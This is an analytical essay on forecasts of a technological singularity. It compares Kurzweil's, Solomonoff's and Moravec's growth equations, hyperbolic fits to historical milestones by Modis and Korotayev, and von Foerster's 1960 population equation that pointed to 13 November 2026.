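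Kurzweil's second derivation has no outside resources:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

He justified the logarithm by a network effect. In a network of n people, he argued, the value to each user grows as log n, so the total value grows as n log n. To solve the equation, let u = ln W. Then du/dt = 1 + u, so u = Ce^t - 1 and

W = exp(Ce^t - 1), where C = 1 + ln W0

Kurzweil printed the solution as exp(e^t), which actually solves dW/dt = W ln W. The slip is harmless, since both are double exponentials.

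The choice of network effect matters much more. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that a network's value grows as n², and putting W² into the equation produces a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil rejected Metcalfe's rule because the internet does not become twice as valuable to him when it doubles in size. That observation doesn't establish that the value to each user grows logarithmically. If it grew as n^0.1, doubling the network would raise that value by only 7%, and the equation would still have a finite-time singularity.

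### Solomonoff's loop

The models that reach infinity in finite time go back to Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion, which Vinge quotes. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines.

I. J. Good gave no timescale for his intelligence explosion. In Solomonoff's loop, computer speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another half a year, and so on, so it becomes infinite after four years. This assumes that the machine researchers keep their old computers until each doubling is complete. If they upgraded continuously, speed V, starting at 1, would follow dV/dt = (ln 2/2)V², with time in years, and become infinite after 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9.

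As Ord recounts, Moravec noticed that the loop can blow up in finite time even if speed doesn't double with each generation. It is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first, because the design times then shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their sum is finite. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the sum is infinite and there is no blow-up.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out a more detailed model. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Spending on AI at a rate R enlarges the community, and a larger community makes computing power cheaper faster:

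dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Solomonoff set A to 0.173, so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² - 1)/2 + R

The square makes c infinite at a finite date for any positive R. With R = 1, a year's spending at the initial prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff put the blow-up 4.62 years away. He got 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 for R = 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold delays the blow-up by about 17 years. (Exact integration gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years.)

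Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly equal to the computer science community, would then have cost $100 billion. With the price halving every four years, they would cost $100 million by 2025, and spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later, in 2036. Solomonoff did not expect infinity and settled on a community 100 times as large, which his equation reaches only six weeks before the infinity point. The price trend accounts for 40 of the forecast's 51 years and the feedback for the other 11.

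Solomonoff's price for 2025 works out at $10,000 per brain, or about $30,000 in today's money. This is within the range of $22,000 to $57,000 that Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power implies at late-2025 chip prices. The match is partly luck. By Kurzweil's formula, $10 million in 1985 bought about a millionth of the computing power he attributes to a brain, but prices then fell far faster than Solomonoff assumed.

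The rest of the model has done less well. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, thousands of times Solomonoff's budget even after adjusting for inflation. At that level of spending, his equation goes to infinity within months if hardware equal to a brain can do a computer scientist's work. Solomonoff thought AI needed a general theory of problem solving as well as hardware. He said the theory could take one to 50 years, and his 2036 date assumes that it arrives in time.

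The economist Robin Hanson made a similar objection in 1996, when Yudkowsky was promoting the four-year loop on an internet mailing list. In a passage preserved in Lorrey's *Re* (1996), Hanson replied that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two "subjective" years of a machine's work. Moore's law gives the calendar time each doubling took while a large and growing industry worked on it, so it doesn't show that a fixed amount of thinking produces each doubling.

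### Moravec's equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started from the idea that the gains from separate innovations multiply. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for a task and a new circuit design doubles the chip's speed, the task runs four times as fast. Computing power V should then be exponential in knowledge W, so that V = exp(W) in units that remove all the constants.

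Suppose first that a fixed number of people do the research without help from computers. Knowledge grows steadily, dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = exp(t). This is ordinary Moore's law. Now suppose that computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed:

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

Separating the variables gives exp(-W) dW = dt. Integrating, and counting time from the blow-up, gives exp(-W) = -t and therefore

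V = -1/t

This is hyperbolic growth that becomes infinite at t = 0.

Moravec thought the assumption V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a larger store of it may take more computing. He therefore tried weaker links between V and W. The blow-up still occurred when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root or fourth root, and when he set V = W². It did not occur with V = W, which is Kurzweil's first model. The boundary therefore lay somewhere between W and W², which surprised Moravec because he had expected tame behaviour there.

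Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, located it. He wrote an exponent slightly above 1 as (n+1)/n:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at t = 0

Separating the variables and integrating gives n(1 - x^(-1/n)) = t, so

x = (n/(n - t))^n

The solution blows up at t = n. An exponent of 2 means n = 1, and an exponent of 1.01 means n = 100. As n increases, the blow-up comes later and the curve approaches e^t.

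Moravec then looked for rules that grow faster than x but more slowly than any such power. He tried x(1 + log x), which is the same expression as Kurzweil's W + W ln W, and found the solution exp(e^t - 1), which has no blow-up. When he squared the factor (1 + log x), the blow-up returned.

The table applies these rules to the same case as before, a quantity that starts at 100 and initially grows at 5% a year. In the rules, x is the quantity divided by its starting value.

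| Growth rate proportional to | After 10 years | After 20 years | Blow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 165 | 272 | never |
| x^1.1 | 167 | 287 | year 200 |
| x^1.5 | 178 | 400 | year 40 |
| x² | 200 | infinite | year 20 |
| x(1 + ln x) | 191 | 557 | never |
| x(1 + ln x)² | 272 | infinite | year 20 |

Fast early growth is a poor guide to whether a curve will blow up. After 20 years the double exponential is almost twice as high as the curve with exponent 1.1, and it stays ahead until the last instant before year 200, when the other curve overtakes it and goes to infinity.

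### Infinite knowledge in a finite world

In the letters, Kurzweil argued that there was no good theoretical reason for knowledge to grow as a power of itself greater than 1. Sandberg quotes him as saying he could justify one factor proportional to the number of people a network serves and another proportional to the logarithm of that number. Ord quotes him as finding it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". The double exponential avoided this problem and, in Kurzweil's view, already matched the data.

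The objection to infinity is sound, but it doesn't favour the double exponential. A finite world limits the possible amount of computation, and a double exponential exceeds any such limit in a finite time. By 2100, Kurzweil's fitted formula has $1,000 buying 2 × 10^58 calculations per second, more than 100 million for every atom in the Earth. His curve must eventually fail too, and the finite size of the world doesn't show which curve is more accurate until then.

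In a comment reproduced in *Singularity*, a mailing-list post, the physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford argued that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. For example, subtracting a millionth of x³ from the rule dx/dt = x² caps x at one million. But starting from x = 1, the curve still reaches half a million at almost exactly the time when the original would have become infinite. Resistance that becomes significant only at high values of x therefore removes the infinity but hardly changes the date of the transition.

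Both men conceded points. Moravec gave up V = exp(W) as a general rule. Kurzweil accepted in his 2005 appendix that any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity. He called his own assumption that V is proportional to W conservative, because innovations tend to multiply one another, and used some of Moravec's examples, such as better circuits and algorithms. Had he included that multiplication in his first model, the model would have become Moravec's, which reaches a singularity without outside resources.

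Vinge (2005) said in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* that his idea of the singularity never required anything to become infinite. He was more concerned that software might fail to keep up with hardware. In notes from 2003, included in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he called this the strongest argument against a singularity and half-seriously proposed a law that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware.

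Vinge's law fits neatly into Moravec's equations. Moravec considered it most realistic that people would keep working at a steady pace while computers contributed more and more, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. With V = exp(W), this becomes

dV/dt = V(1 + V)

which blows up. If machines' contribution to research grows only as the logarithm of their computing power, the equation is instead

dV/dt = V(1 + ln V)

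which is Kurzweil's second equation, with computing power in place of knowledge. The difference between Kurzweil and Moravec then comes down to how much more research a computer does when it becomes ten times as fast. If it does ten times as much, there is a blow-up date. If each tenfold gain in speed adds only the same fixed amount of research, there is none. Vinge meant his law as a way for the singularity to fail, but in this equation progress still accelerates and could still produce superhuman AI.

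### How Vinge arrived at 2005 to 2030

Vinge based his dates mainly on the hardware trend, not on any of these equations. He also cited estimates of how far hardware still had to go. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were 10 to 40 years from matching the brain's raw power, or 2002 to 2032. Vinge gave a definite range because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past 30 years promising results within 30 years.

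A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, which could make the gap as large as 10^10. If hardware doubled in power every 1.7 years, the smaller gap would close in 17 years, in 2009, and the larger one in 56 years, in 2048. Vinge also expected false starts with software, so he thought machines might need considerably more computing power than a brain before they became self-aware.

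This is a trend forecast with a threshold, like Kurzweil's. Feedback begins after the threshold is crossed, when greater-than-human intelligence takes over research and progress becomes much faster. Vinge also wrote that if the singularity were not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because designers could not automate the increasingly complex work of improving it. In 2003 he still considered his range reasonable. The price-performance of computing has since improved more slowly than Kurzweil's formula predicted, but it has not levelled off, and four years of Vinge's range remain.

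### Why the price record cannot choose the equation

Even with a century of data, Nagy and colleagues could not distinguish a hyperbola from a double exponential. More data of the same kind may not help much, because people did nearly all the research during most of the period on record. The disputed term, the contribution of machines, was then too small to have a clear effect on prices.

Under Moravec's equation dV/dt = V(1 + V), growth is almost exactly exponential while V is small, so a departure from exponential growth could become detectable only a few years before the blow-up. Suppose that people without help from computers would double the price-performance of computing every 1.7 years, the rate Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips. Seven years before the blow-up, the doubling time would still be about 1.6 years. It would fall below 1.4 years, the lower end of Epoch AI's confidence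 interval, only about four years before the blow-up.

A steady exponential trend in chip prices is therefore compatible both with no blow-up and with one before 2035. The share of research done by machines would be a more sensitive indicator. In Moravec's equation that share is V/(1 + V), which is about 6% seven years before the blow-up and 20% four years before. To fix a date, a forecaster would also need to know whether the machines' contribution was growing in proportion to their computing power or only as its logarithm.

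## Fitting a curve to the milestones of history

Records of computing prices go back little more than a century, but Kurzweil also looked for acceleration over a far longer period. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" runs from the birth of the galaxy to the Internet, and the intervals between great events on it shrink from billions of years to a few decades. Kurzweil did not calculate a date from the chart, but other researchers have fitted curves to similar data and found finite-time singularities between 2004 and 2038. Theodore Modis, the physicist who assembled the events for one version of the chart, thinks the pace of change has already peaked.

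### What the chart shows

In this literature, a milestone is an event that changed how life or society works, such as the first cells with nuclei, stone tools, writing or the steam engine. Each milestone is one dot on a graph. The horizontal axis shows how many years before the present it occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed until the next milestone. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal ratios. The dots lie close to a straight line, with the gap to the next milestone shrinking about tenfold for every tenfold drop in years before the present.

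On such a line, the gap after each milestone is a fixed fraction of the time between that milestone and the present. If the fraction is one half, the next milestone comes a million years after one that occurred 2 million years ago, and a century after one that occurred 200 years ago. The gaps keep halving, like the design times in Solomonoff's loop, so the rate of milestones grows hyperbolically towards a definite date.

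The horizontal axis of Kurzweil's chart counts back from the present, so the present is the chart's definite date. Kevin Drum (2005), in the Washington Monthly, noticed that the dots stopped about 30 years before the book came out. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that the chart shows only past acceleration and that extending a plot with a logarithmic time axis is invalid.

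Kurzweil is right that the extension is invalid, but his reply also means that the chart cannot date the singularity, despite its title. A forecaster who wants a date has to treat the end of the countdown as an unknown and estimate it from the data.

### How Modis built the list

Kurzweil published several versions of the chart. The best documented one uses Modis's list of 28 "canonical milestones", leaving out the first, the Big Bang. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) explains that he collected 15 timelines of turning points in the history of the universe, life and humanity, which gave him 302 events. He counted the events in time intervals that grow longer further into the past and defined a milestone wherever they clustered, usually dating it to the cluster's average. One milestone, dated to 1950, combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second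 World War, the Cold War and Sputnik.

Modis acknowledges weaknesses in the data. He considers only 12 of the 15 timelines independent. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer provided one without dates, so Modis added them. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" covered the whole period with dates.

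To turn the list into a measure of change, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important, which would make superhuman AI no more important than the first flowering plants. Under this assumption, the change each milestone brings is inversely proportional to the time until the next one.

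### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted an equation to Modis's list. Andrey Korotayev, who works at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, also took 1 divided by the gap, which he treats as the number of milestones per year, y. He let x be the number of years left before an unknown date T, and looked for the T that gave the best power law. The answer was T = 2029, with

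y = 2.054/x^1.003

The exponent is so close to 1 that he dropped it and wrote y = 2.054/(2029 - t), where t is the calendar year. This function solves dy/dt = y²/2.054, the power law with a growth exponent of 2. It gives a rate of about one milestone per million years for 2 million years ago, one per thousand years for the first century CE and one per century for around 1829.

The hyperbola fits with an R² of 0.9989, where 1 would be perfect. An exponential curve has an R² of 0.28, according to the later version of the study, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). Kurzweil described the acceleration as exponential. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil missed the hyperbola, since Kurzweil's book includes a graph of one a few pages after the countdown chart.

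Korotayev doubted the whole approach until he saw a second list, and he still has many complaints about the choice and dating of the milestones. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had independently compiled this list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", mostly from Russian works and using none of Modis's sources. The two lists agree on both name and date for only one event, the origin of life. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. But the best fit to Panov's list was y = 1.886/x^1.01, with an R² of 0.9991 and a singularity in 2027.

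Korotayev reads the date in the late 2020s as an inflection point after which global change slows down, rather than a point at which progress becomes infinite. He thinks the slowdown began some decades earlier. His main evidence is world population, which followed a hyperbola with almost the same blow-up date until its growth began to slow in the early 1970s. Akop Nazaretyan, who also works on Big History, instead expects a transition around the middle of this century more profound than the agricultural or industrial revolution.

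*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* points out that these models contain no limiting factor, such as scarce resources, so the date they blow up is unrelated to the date a real limit takes effect. Korotayev's case for a slowdown therefore has to rest on his other evidence.

### Modis's bell curve

Modis fitted an exponential curve and the growth rate of a logistic curve to his own list of milestones. He plotted the change per milestone against the milestone's number in the list instead of its date, because almost all the milestones would be crowded together at the end of a calendar axis. The growth rate of a logistic curve is bell-shaped. It rises almost exponentially, peaks when the logistic is halfway to its ceiling and then falls.

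Modis's exponential is a function of milestone number rather than time. Each gap between milestones is 2.1 times shorter than the one before, so the milestones converge on a finite date, around 2022. Plotted against time, the curve is a hyperbola, essentially the one that Korotayev fitted. Modis rejects this curve, and he and Korotayev disagree with Kurzweil for different reasons.

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, gives the dates of the next five milestones on each curve:

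| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The paper grew out of a talk in September 2021. By then all five milestones predicted by the exponential curve should have arrived, but Modis saw none on the scale of the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He concluded that the logistic curve was right and that change is now at its maximum. On that curve, people born in the 1940s will have lived through more change than anyone before or after them.

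The exponential has failed, because it implied that something would become infinite in 2022 and nothing did. The evidence for the logistic is much weaker than this evidence against the exponential. Modis reports that the two curves fit about equally well except at the most recent data point, the 45-year gap between the milestones of 1950 and 1995, where the exponential implies a gap of about 29 years. The 1995 milestone combines the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Adding the microprocessor as a milestone around 1975 would split the 45 years into gaps of 25 and 20, and the sign of a slowdown would disappear.

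Testing the forecasts runs into the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether a milestone has occurred. Korotayev's equation, extended from 1995, predicts milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. An AI researcher could easily name a candidate for each, but Modis would probably reject most of them. His update, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does mention AI alongside the Internet. If modern AI counts as milestone 29 and dates from the early or mid-2020s, it came about a decade earlier than the logistic predicted and about 15 years later than the exponential predicted. The gap since the Internet would be less than 30 years, the shortest on the list, so the acceleration would have resumed.

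The curve does not predict what the milestones of 2033 and 2078 will be. Modis suggested that the first might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and the second might be teleportation or the creation of life. He also mentioned that Boyer's two undated predictions, that humans would devastate the environment and then disappear, might match these dates.

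### Must growth end soon?

Modis argues more broadly that natural growth never stays exponential but always turns into an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that his exponentials will eventually level off, but expects this to happen so long after the singularity that it doesn't matter. He also argues that new technologies keep taking over from old ones. Modis replies that the envelope of such a cascade is itself an S-curve, so it levels off too.

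The main disagreement is about how far away the ceiling is, and Modis argues that it must be close. When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is already 15% higher than the S-curve, and he thinks most people would no longer confuse the two. He also argues that a process below roughly 10% of its ceiling cannot yet have a serious effect on society, just as a seedling below a tenth of its final height can still be eaten by a rabbit. In his examples (US oil production, transistor counts and world population), growth became socially important at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. A trend that is already transforming society should therefore have at most a 14-fold increase left.

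The price-performance of computing contradicts this rule, because computers had clearly transformed society by 2005, before the 11,200-fold gain of the next 18 years. The data also don't determine the curve's ceiling. When Modis fitted an S-curve to world population in the twentieth century, it levelled off below 10 billion. When he used data since the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75%, which put the midpoint of the first curve at the very bottom of the second.

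His forecasts have a mixed record. An S-curve he fitted to US deaths from AIDS up to 1988 had a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths, and the figures for the following decade confirmed it. But he also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population for some time, and about two-thirds of the world's people are now online. The S-curve was the right shape in both cases, but he mistook the first part of the Internet's growth for most of it.

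### How much the date depends on the method

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* offers a mechanism for the hyperbola. It treats new milestones as combinations of earlier ones, such as a tool made from existing parts. The number of possible combinations multiplies with every addition, so with M milestones so far,

dM/dt = v e^(βM)

where v sets the time scale and β measures how much each new milestone speeds up the arrival of the next. Moravec's equation for knowledge has the same form, and here too the rate of progress is hyperbolic. The equation does not prove that history works by combination, because a fit to two dozen dates cannot distinguish this mechanism from any other that produces a hyperbola.

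The paper's fits put the singularity in 2058 using Modis's list of milestones and in 2016 using Panov's. The first date is 20 years too late because the paper counts Modis's "years ago" from 2020, whereas he counted from 2000. The corrected date is 2038, give or take about 18 years. Panov had also calculated a date from his own list, using a different method.

| List | Who fitted it | Blow-up date |
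| --- | --- | --- |
| Modis | Modis (exponential in milestone number) | about 2022 |
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis | *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, corrected | 2038 |
| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* | 2016 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |

For each list, the choice of fitting method moves the date of the singularity by 16 years or more. Korotayev's near-perfect R² of 0.9989 hides this uncertainty. His milestone rates span about eight powers of ten, and over such a range that R² still allows typical errors of around 20% in each gap between milestones. For example, his equation implies a gap of 63 years after 1900, compared with 50 in the list, and 38 years after 1950, compared with 45. Only the last few gaps constrain the date much, because moving the singularity by 20 years makes no visible difference to a point plotted a million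 years back.

A high R² is also easy to get on this kind of plot. The gap between an event and the next one can't exceed the time left until the end of the list, and is usually a fair fraction of it, so the two shrink together regardless of what happened in history. A power law fitted to 27 dates drawn uniformly at random on a logarithmic scale between 10 billion years ago and 1995 would typically still have an R² of about 0.96.

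One way to test the date is to ask what earlier observers would have predicted. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) did this in *Doomsday* for their hyperbola of world population. They found that Charlemagne could have predicted its blow-up date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* misreports these margins of error as the number of years until the singularity, so that Charlemagne expects it 300 years after his own time.

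The same exercise is possible with Modis's milestones. Suppose an observer at each milestone knows only the length of the gap that has just ended, and uses Korotayev's constant of 2.054. The observer in 560 predicts a singularity in 1611, and the one in 1461 predicts 2411. The later predictions are 2106 from the observer in 1775, 2032 from 1900, 2003 from 1950 and 2042 from 1995. These are closer together, as they should be if the hyperbola is real. But each observer places the singularity about as far ahead as the last gap was long, so a single unusual gap can still move the date by decades.

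### Steps instead of a smooth curve

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* also questions whether there is any singularity to put a date on. Its equation treats milestones as a smooth flow, but real milestones come one at a time. If a modeller advances the equation in fixed time steps, as in the hyperinflation study, the rate of milestones stays finite at every date.

The paper illustrates this by forecasting the next milestones on Modis's list one after another. With the 20-year correction, they come in 2025 and 2045, and the second is later than the smooth curve's singularity in 2038. The example is less convincing than it looks, because forecasting from one milestone to the next only delays the singularity by 45 years, whereas fixed time steps remove it. Each step in the forecast lasts exactly one gap between milestones, and the equation makes each gap 1.513 times shorter than the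 last, so the gaps have a finite sum and infinitely many milestones arrive by about 2083.

### Memory and the choice of events

All these fits take the list of milestones as given. But people remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones, so a list can show acceleration even if the true pace never changed. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) imagines drawing Kurzweil's chart in 1906. The list might contain the printing press (450 years earlier), the steam engine (200), the railway (100), the telegraph (70), the telephone (30) and radio (12). According to the essay, these dates would have pointed to a singularity around 1945.

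In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found a pattern in historical milestones by counting back in human lifetimes of about 80 years. He placed the spread of modern humans from Africa 2^9 lifetimes ago, the first civilisations and writing 2^6, and the invention of printing in China 2^4, each accurate to within about 10%. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* suggests that the pattern may come from how people record the past rather than from history itself. In it, he proposes that both people and history books give equal space to ever longer periods, so that events two to four lifetimes ago get as much room as those four to eight lifetimes ago. Important events would then always seem to accelerate towards the present, which might explain why there have always been prophets announcing the end.

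This rule closely reproduces Korotayev's equation. A chronicler who remembers one event per doubling of distance lists events from 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The gap after an event x years ago is x/2 years, so the milestone rate is 2/x. Korotayev's constants are 2.05 for Modis's list and 1.89 for Panov's. The match doesn't prove that memory created the pattern, since a real acceleration could have the same constant, but it does show that the pattern can be explained without one.

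It also weakens Korotayev's best argument, the agreement between two independent lists. Modis and Panov used different sources, but both worked around the year 2000, and both Russian and Western textbooks cover the twentieth century in more detail than the twelfth. If memory shaped both lists, they should have similar constants and singularities close to the date of compilation. Panov's result of 2004 fits this well. Korotayev's dates of 2027 and 2029 fit less well, but the differences between methods in the table are too large for those extra 25 years to be strong evidence against this explanation.

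A second problem is that whoever compiles the list decides what counts as one event. Technology Liberation Front complains that Kurzweil treats the telephone, electricity and radio as a single milestone, although each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer. Three separate milestones about 15 years apart would have broken the straight line. Logarithmic axes also make errors hard to see, since doubling or halving an event's age barely moves its point.

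Modis raised the memory problem himself after someone told him that he should have included Facebook. In an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was, or even the Internet. He conceded that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the crowding of milestones. In his 2025 update, he answers that people are unlikely to have forgotten anything of the highest importance over a relatively short historical period. That is plausible for the past few centuries, but only the last few milestones fall within them.

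Few of the critics doubt that change has sped up since the Stone Age. Technology Liberation Front accepts that human technology develops faster than biological evolution and that recent progress has been faster than progress thousands of years ago. But the date of the singularity depends on how much change has sped up, and a list of remembered events cannot measure that. To measure it, a forecaster needs a quantity that means the same thing in every century, such as the number of people alive.

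## The population equation that pointed to 13 November 2026

World population is such a quantity, and a fit to it produced the best-known singularity date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. They put the date on which the curve reaches infinity, Friday, 13 November 2026, in the title of their paper in *Science*. That day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive and population growth slowing.

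### More people, faster growth

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow growth. Animals compete for food, so each one leaves fewer surviving offspring as numbers rise, and the population follows a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for fruit flies in milk bottles but thought people were different, because people communicate and can form coalitions. In a large enough coalition they stop competing with each other and play a two-player game, humanity against nature. A bigger population would then be better at fending off famine and disease, so growth per person should rise with the number of people N:

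(1/N) dN/dt = cN^(a-1)

Multiplying by N gives the power law dN/dt = cN^a. With a above 1, the solution blows up at a date T:

N = K/(T - t)^(1/(a-1))

They estimated the three constants by least squares:

- T = 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years
- K = 1.79 × 10^11, give or take 0.14 × 10^11
- 1/(a-1) = 0.990, give or take 0.009

The growth exponent a is therefore 2.01, almost exactly the standard hyperbola. As a rule of thumb, the population in any year is 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and the next doubling takes half the time left. (The paper prints 0.445 of the time left, which doesn't follow from its own constants.)

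The three researchers used 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, though they left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. They took the estimates from encyclopaedias, almanacs, demographers' books and League of Nations yearbooks, and threw out any that seemed to be copied from one another. The typical gap between estimate and curve was 7%, which is very close given that the early figures are scholars' guesses, since nobody counted the world's population for most of those centuries.

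Von Foerster and colleagues also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They remarked that the assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back, so they knew the equation did not apply to the very distant past.

### Which part was the joke

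The fitted T falls in mid-November 2026, but its error of five and a half years either way is too large to identify a particular day. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. TIME reported in 1960 that he was using the equation to draw attention to his argument that accelerating growth must end in trouble. The paper argued that technology had always kept up with population, so starvation would not stop the growth, and our great-great-grandchildren would instead be "squeezed to death". It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population that would keep births equal to deaths. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family.

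People who have studied von Foerster's intentions disagree about how much further the joke went. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to model a self-regulating system with a fixed rule, and to persuade people to limit population before finite resources did. The historian Alan MacEachern, who has read von Foerster's papers, is less sure. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes a trained magician who defended the article in print without ever dropping the pose, and who once wrote a withering reply to a critical letter before learning that the letter was itself a joke. MacEachern adds that von Foerster never wrote about human demography again. But *The scientific revolution in demography* (Umpleby,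 1990) cites a 1966 laboratory report by von Foerster called *The Numbers of Man, Past and Future*, which suggests that he took the subject fairly seriously.

The fit itself was serious. The paper's subtitle states the condition: population approaches infinity *if* it grows as it has grown for two millennia.

### Kremer's mechanism

Coalitions against nature only loosely explain such a precise exponent. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a tighter explanation, in which more people produce more inventions, which in turn support more people.

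Let q be the level of technology, measured by the number of people the land can feed at subsistence. As long as people are poor, any extra food goes into more surviving children, so the population rises until N = q. Suppose also that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and that each invention improves existing technology by a certain percentage. A plough or a crop rotation helps everyone who hears of it, however many they are, so the gain isn't divided among them. Then

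dq/dt = hNq

where h measures how inventive people are. Since N = q, this becomes

dN/dt = hN²

The exponent is exactly 2. Kremer also allowed for each extra worker on the same land adding less output than the last, which changes the constant but not the exponent.

Using population estimates going back a million years, Kremer showed that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population for most of that time. This is the same hyperbola over a longer period, with even more guesswork in the earliest estimates. His second test, which doesn't depend on fitting a curve, compared populations that rising seas had cut off from one another when the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago. If inventions come from people, the regions with the most people should have pulled ahead. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had about 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia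 about 0.03. Tasmania had simpler tools than mainland Australia, and the few people on tiny Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

The ranking matches the model's prediction, although the five places also differed in climate, crops and animals fit for farming. It supports the claim that larger populations invent more, but it can't show that the exponent is 2 rather than, say, 1.7.

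### The formula against the count

The table compares the 1960 formula, worked out for the middle of each year, with the United Nations' present estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades the forecast looked good, and if anything too cautious. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two follow-ups in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. The figures in the table are consistent with the second title, with population about 12% above the formula in 1975 and 7% above it in 1987. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, wrote that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway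 to doomsday, but by today's estimates it was about level with the formula that year.

The trend had broken long before. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the late 1960s and has mostly fallen since. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left until November 2026, so it keeps rising, and it overtook the real rate in the early 1970s. By 1987 the formula's rate was 2.5% a year, while the real one was about 1.8%. Around 1993, when the predicted and actual totals matched almost perfectly, the formula's rate was 3% and the real one about 1.5%. The totals matched then because the very fast growth of the 1960s had put the actual population above the curve, and the curve took twenty years to catch up.

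This is why writers give such different dates for the equation's failure. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) describes the equation as on track through 1973, which is about right for the growth rate. MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993, which is right for the total population. The growth rate is the better check on a forecast of accelerating growth, because the total can stay close to the forecast for decades after the acceleration has stopped.

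The forecast fails even allowing for its stated margin of error, which runs to the spring of 2032. With T moved to 2032, the formula gives about 27 billion people for 2025, more than three times the true number.

### The variable the equation lacked

Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Medicine, sanitation and better food first lower death rates, and the population grows quickly because birth rates stay high. Birth rates fall later, as parents expect their children to survive, contraception spreads, women gain schooling and paid work, and children cost more to raise. Growth then slows and may turn negative.

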